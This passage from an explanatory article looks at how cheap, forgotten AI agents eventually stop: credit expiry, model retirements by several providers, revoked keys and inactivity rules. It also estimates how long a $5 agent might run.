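Promotional credit hides a workload's cost only until the credit ends, and what happens next depends on the provider. AWS's *Understanding unexpected charges* says that customers on its paid plan keep their accounts and start paying normal prices once their credit is gone or six months have passed. The first charge might expose a forgotten workload. Azure disables the subscription when the credit runs out and generally gives the customer about 30 days to add more credit or start paying, according to a volunteer moderator in Microsoft Q&A's *I'm out of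 credits, what is the grace period*.

Credit that renews each month can hide a cost for much longer. Anthropic's Max, Ultra and Team plans include monthly credit for model calls, which Anthropic spends before any credit the customer has bought. An idle agent that used $40 of a $100 monthly allowance would not reduce the purchased balance or cause an extra card charge while somebody kept paying for the plan.

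### When the provider retires the model

An agent usually requests a specific model by name, and model providers regularly retire old models. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and it emails customers who are using that model (*Model deprecations*). After the retirement date, requests to the model fail. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026 and will retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027.

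In 2026 Anthropic retired eight Claude models with version dates in their names. Six lasted 12 to 16 months from that date, Claude 3 Opus lasted 22 and Claude 3 Haiku lasted 25. Anthropic says it won't retire Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the cheapest current models, before 7 October 2027. An agent that starts using it in December 2026 should therefore have at least ten months before the model is retired.

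OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires one of its main models. It will shut down GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions on 11 December 2026, about 16 months after their version date, and GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027, after 30 months. OpenAI also retires features, such as prompts that customers store on its servers, which end on 30 November. An agent that relied on one of these prompts could fail even if it used a current model.

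An agent that uses a Google model may keep running after Google retires that model. In October, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. On 1 December, it began sending requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, at the newer model's prices, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Some old agents may still break because the newer model doesn't accept all the same settings. Google also doesn't redirect requests for every old model, and it shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash in June. But an agent may never be affected by a retirement if it uses a name such as "gemini-flash-latest", which Google moves to newer models over time.

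On Azure, Microsoft automatically moves a model deployment to a newer version unless the customer has opted out. If the customer has opted out, the deployment stops working when the model retires.

A model retirement notice can expose an unattended agent before the agent stops working. If nobody remembers using the model, the email is a sign that something is still calling it, and the email goes out whether those calls cost $1 a month or $1,000. Anthropic also lets customers export their usage by access key and model, which would show an old model even if its cost were too small to notice. Neither helps if the email goes to someone who has left and nobody else checks the export.

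If nobody acts, the program may keep running every half hour and making requests that fail. Anthropic doesn't charge for failed requests, so the owner pays only for the server. An agent that runs an open-weight model on its owner's computer doesn't have this problem, because the model's developer can't withdraw a copy the owner has already downloaded.

### Expired keys and unused accounts

An agent also stops if its access key expires or somebody revokes the key. Google had announced that it would reject an older type of Gemini key from September 2026, which could have stopped many forgotten agents at once, whatever they cost. But TechDevNotes, a site that tracks changes to Google's documentation, recorded on 26 September that Google had removed the notice. It's unclear whether Google cancelled the change or only postponed it.

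Some providers delete unused projects or restrict unused features, but these rules tend not to affect a working agent. Google Cloud marks a project for deletion as soon as it has no owner, then deletes it about 30 days later. It exempts projects that show activity in their logs, have a billing account or belong to an organisation, among other conditions. A $5 agent would be exempt because of both its activity and its billing account, and even a free agent could be exempt because of its activity.

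In July, OpenAI applied a similar rule to fine-tuning, the training of a customised version of a model. Customers who hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days could no longer create new ones. A forgotten agent that called such a model every half hour would have preserved its owner's access.

An agent that runs on a home computer and uses Google's free tokens has no prepaid balance to run out and no card to expire, so it could outlast a $5 agent. Google could still change the free allowance or retire the model.

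### What a $5 agent would encounter

Suppose a sole user has an agent that runs on a $4 DigitalOcean server and uses about $1 a month of GPT-6 Luna, bought directly from OpenAI.

| Event | Would the agent encounter it? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Google's ownership check | No, because it runs elsewhere | None |
| Creation alert | Only at the start, if the user set one up | The user recognises the agent and leaves it on |
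| DigitalOcean's free credit ends | Within 60 days, if the user is a new customer | The first $4 charge might expose it |
| Prepaid balance runs out | After about ten months with $10, but not with automatic top-up | Model calls stop, but the server stays on |
| Card expires | Yes, unless another card is on file | The user may notice, or DigitalOcean may eventually power down the server |
| OpenAI retires the model | Probably, if the agent lasts long enough | An email might expose it, and otherwise its calls fail |
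| Deletion for inactivity | Probably not while it is working | None |

These events can end cheap workloads much sooner, though still later than expensive ones. In the earlier invented example, owners found 3% of $5 workloads and 30% of $500 workloads each month, so the average workload would last about 33 months at $5 and just over three at $500. Suppose a failed payment, a retired model or a similar event also ended 5% of the remaining workloads each month at either price. The averages would fall to about 13 months and three months, and the $5 workloads would last about four times as long as the $500 ones instead of ten times as long.

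The 5% is only an assumption, and the true figure probably varies a lot between agents. It could be high for an agent with a small prepaid balance and a model near retirement, and close to zero for one with automatic top-up, a company account that pays by bank transfer and a model name that Google keeps up to date. A low price would still be a good reason to expect the second agent to run for a long time.
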